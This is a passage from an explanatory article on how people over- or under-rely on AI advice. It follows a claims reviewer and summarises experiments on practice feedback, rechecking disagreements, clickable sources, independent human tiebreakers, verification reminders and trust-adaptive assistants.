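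The choice of claims matters as much as the number. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) studied 234 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with an AI's help. Some first practised on eight reviews and learned after each whether the AI had been right. The practice made them rely on the AI less, but it didn't make them better at estimating its accuracy or at knowing when to follow it.

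He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI fail early made people underrate it. They had chosen the practice reviews so that the AI was wrong on half, which let people see how it fails but not how often. A random sample would avoid that problem, though eight cases would still be far too few to estimate its accuracy. A sound accuracy figure may help, since Lu and Yin's participants relied more on the better model once they learned how accurate each was. But no participants in these experiments measured their own accuracy and the AI's on the same cases and then used both figures, so the reviewer's audit is untested as a way of improving trust.

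### Rechecking the disagreements

If the reviewer has time to reopen only some of her files, she should start with those where the AI disagreed. The table shows the share of disputed claims and the share of agreed claims that she had misjudged, for the same AIs and 1,000 claims as before.

| AI | Disputed claims she had wrong | Agreed claims she had wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 95% accurate | 89% | 2% |
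| Independent, 80% accurate | 63% | 10% |
| Copies her on half of claims | 63% | 22% |

With the copying AI, disputed files are still the best place to look, but 180 of her 300 mistakes are in the files where she and the AI agree. She should therefore also reopen a few of those at random, or she will never find the mistakes they share.

People don't always treat disagreement with an AI as a reason to check. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice that contradicted people's tentative view was usually wrong, yet it made them more confident and less likely to withhold an answer. Paying them for accuracy reduced the problem, but much of it remained.

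When the reviewer reopens a file, she needs evidence that doesn't depend on her first answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. So the reviewer should follow the AI's link to the payment rule before she reads its argument.

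She could also ask a colleague who has seen neither answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten existing datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, fake videos and re-arrest. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person breaks the tie without the AI's help. On average, this method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves.

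When people disagreed with the AI, it was right about 62% of the time. People who saw its advice and decided alone switched to it 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling right advice from wrong. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but also in 53% of those where it was wrong. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, even when nobody has seen anyone else's answer.

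If the reviewer and a colleague are each right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and all their mistakes are unrelated, the method would give 82.6% accuracy. That is slightly better than always following the AI, and the reviewer wouldn't need to know which of them is more accurate. But the colleague would have to judge the 38% of claims on which the reviewer and the AI disagree. In Berger and colleagues' data, the share needing a second person ranged from 20% to 49%. They combined answers that people had already given, so the method still needs a live test. It did worse than advice with explanations in some comparisons on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so the tiebreaker was little better than chance.

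Simply showing people another opinion helps less. In Lu, Wang and Yin's *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people judged whether film reviews were positive after seeing an AI's prediction and sometimes a second opinion. In two experiments with 944 people in total, the second opinion made people follow wrong predictions less often but also reject right ones more often. In the first experiment, it didn't reliably change their accuracy, and they took longer. The effects were similar whether the second opinion was labeled as coming from a person or from another AI.

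A third experiment, with 336 people, let participants ask for the second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed fewer wrong predictions without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. This result is weaker evidence than the others because participants chose whether to ask.

### Making people stop and think

Some designers slow users down to get them to check an AI's answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of doing this on 400 people. Everyone first answered two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had arranged to be wrong about as often as it was right. Some people saw a reminder to verify the advice, others saw its least certain words highlighted, and others got the reasoning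 but had to work out the final answer themselves.

All three made people more cautious, but mostly about good advice as well as bad. Only the reminder made people reliably better at telling the two apart, and only on the logic questions. People took much longer when the final answer was left out. Across all versions, people answered 36% of the logic questions correctly on their own and 46% with the advice. Someone who always chose correctly between her own answer and the AI's would have reached 62%. People also tended to gain more confidence when they had made the wrong choice.

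The participants had all written down an answer first, so that step wasn't enough to make them good at judging the advice. The experiment was also short, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears every time.

An alternative is to hide the AI's answer while people do part of the work. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the AI's two likeliest answers raised their accuracy by 17 points on questions the AI had got right, but by only 5 points, which could be due to chance, on those it had got wrong. This imbalance didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers.

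Users may not tolerate much prompting to think before they accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people do this, and people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced over-reliance most. An interface could limit the annoyance by interrupting users only when they seem likely to go wrong.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) built assistants that adapt to the user's trust. People answered 30 questions and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after each one. When trust fell below 5, the assistant gave reasons for its next answer. When trust rose above 8, it gave reasons why its next answer might be wrong. Without these explanations, doctors in the study accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

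In an experiment with a small language model and 60 people answering science questions, the adaptive assistant raised accuracy on disputed questions from 58% to 68% when trust was very high or very low. When trust was high, people followed its wrong answers 42% of the time instead of 56%. In a separate test, a forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance. Giving the counterarguments on every question helped less than giving them only when trust was high, perhaps because people stop reading them closely.

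The main difficulty is that these participants learned the right answer after every question, so they could base their trust on how often the AI was right. Without feedback, trust may rise because the AI keeps agreeing, and an assistant that then argued against its own answer might be very useful. Srinivasan and Thomason didn't test that. They counted only questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed, so the results don't show whether counterarguments would make someone reconsider an answer both had gotten wrong. An ordinary chatbot would also have to ask users how much they trust it, because the researchers' attempts to infer trust from past answers were too inaccurate to show reliably when it was too high or too low.
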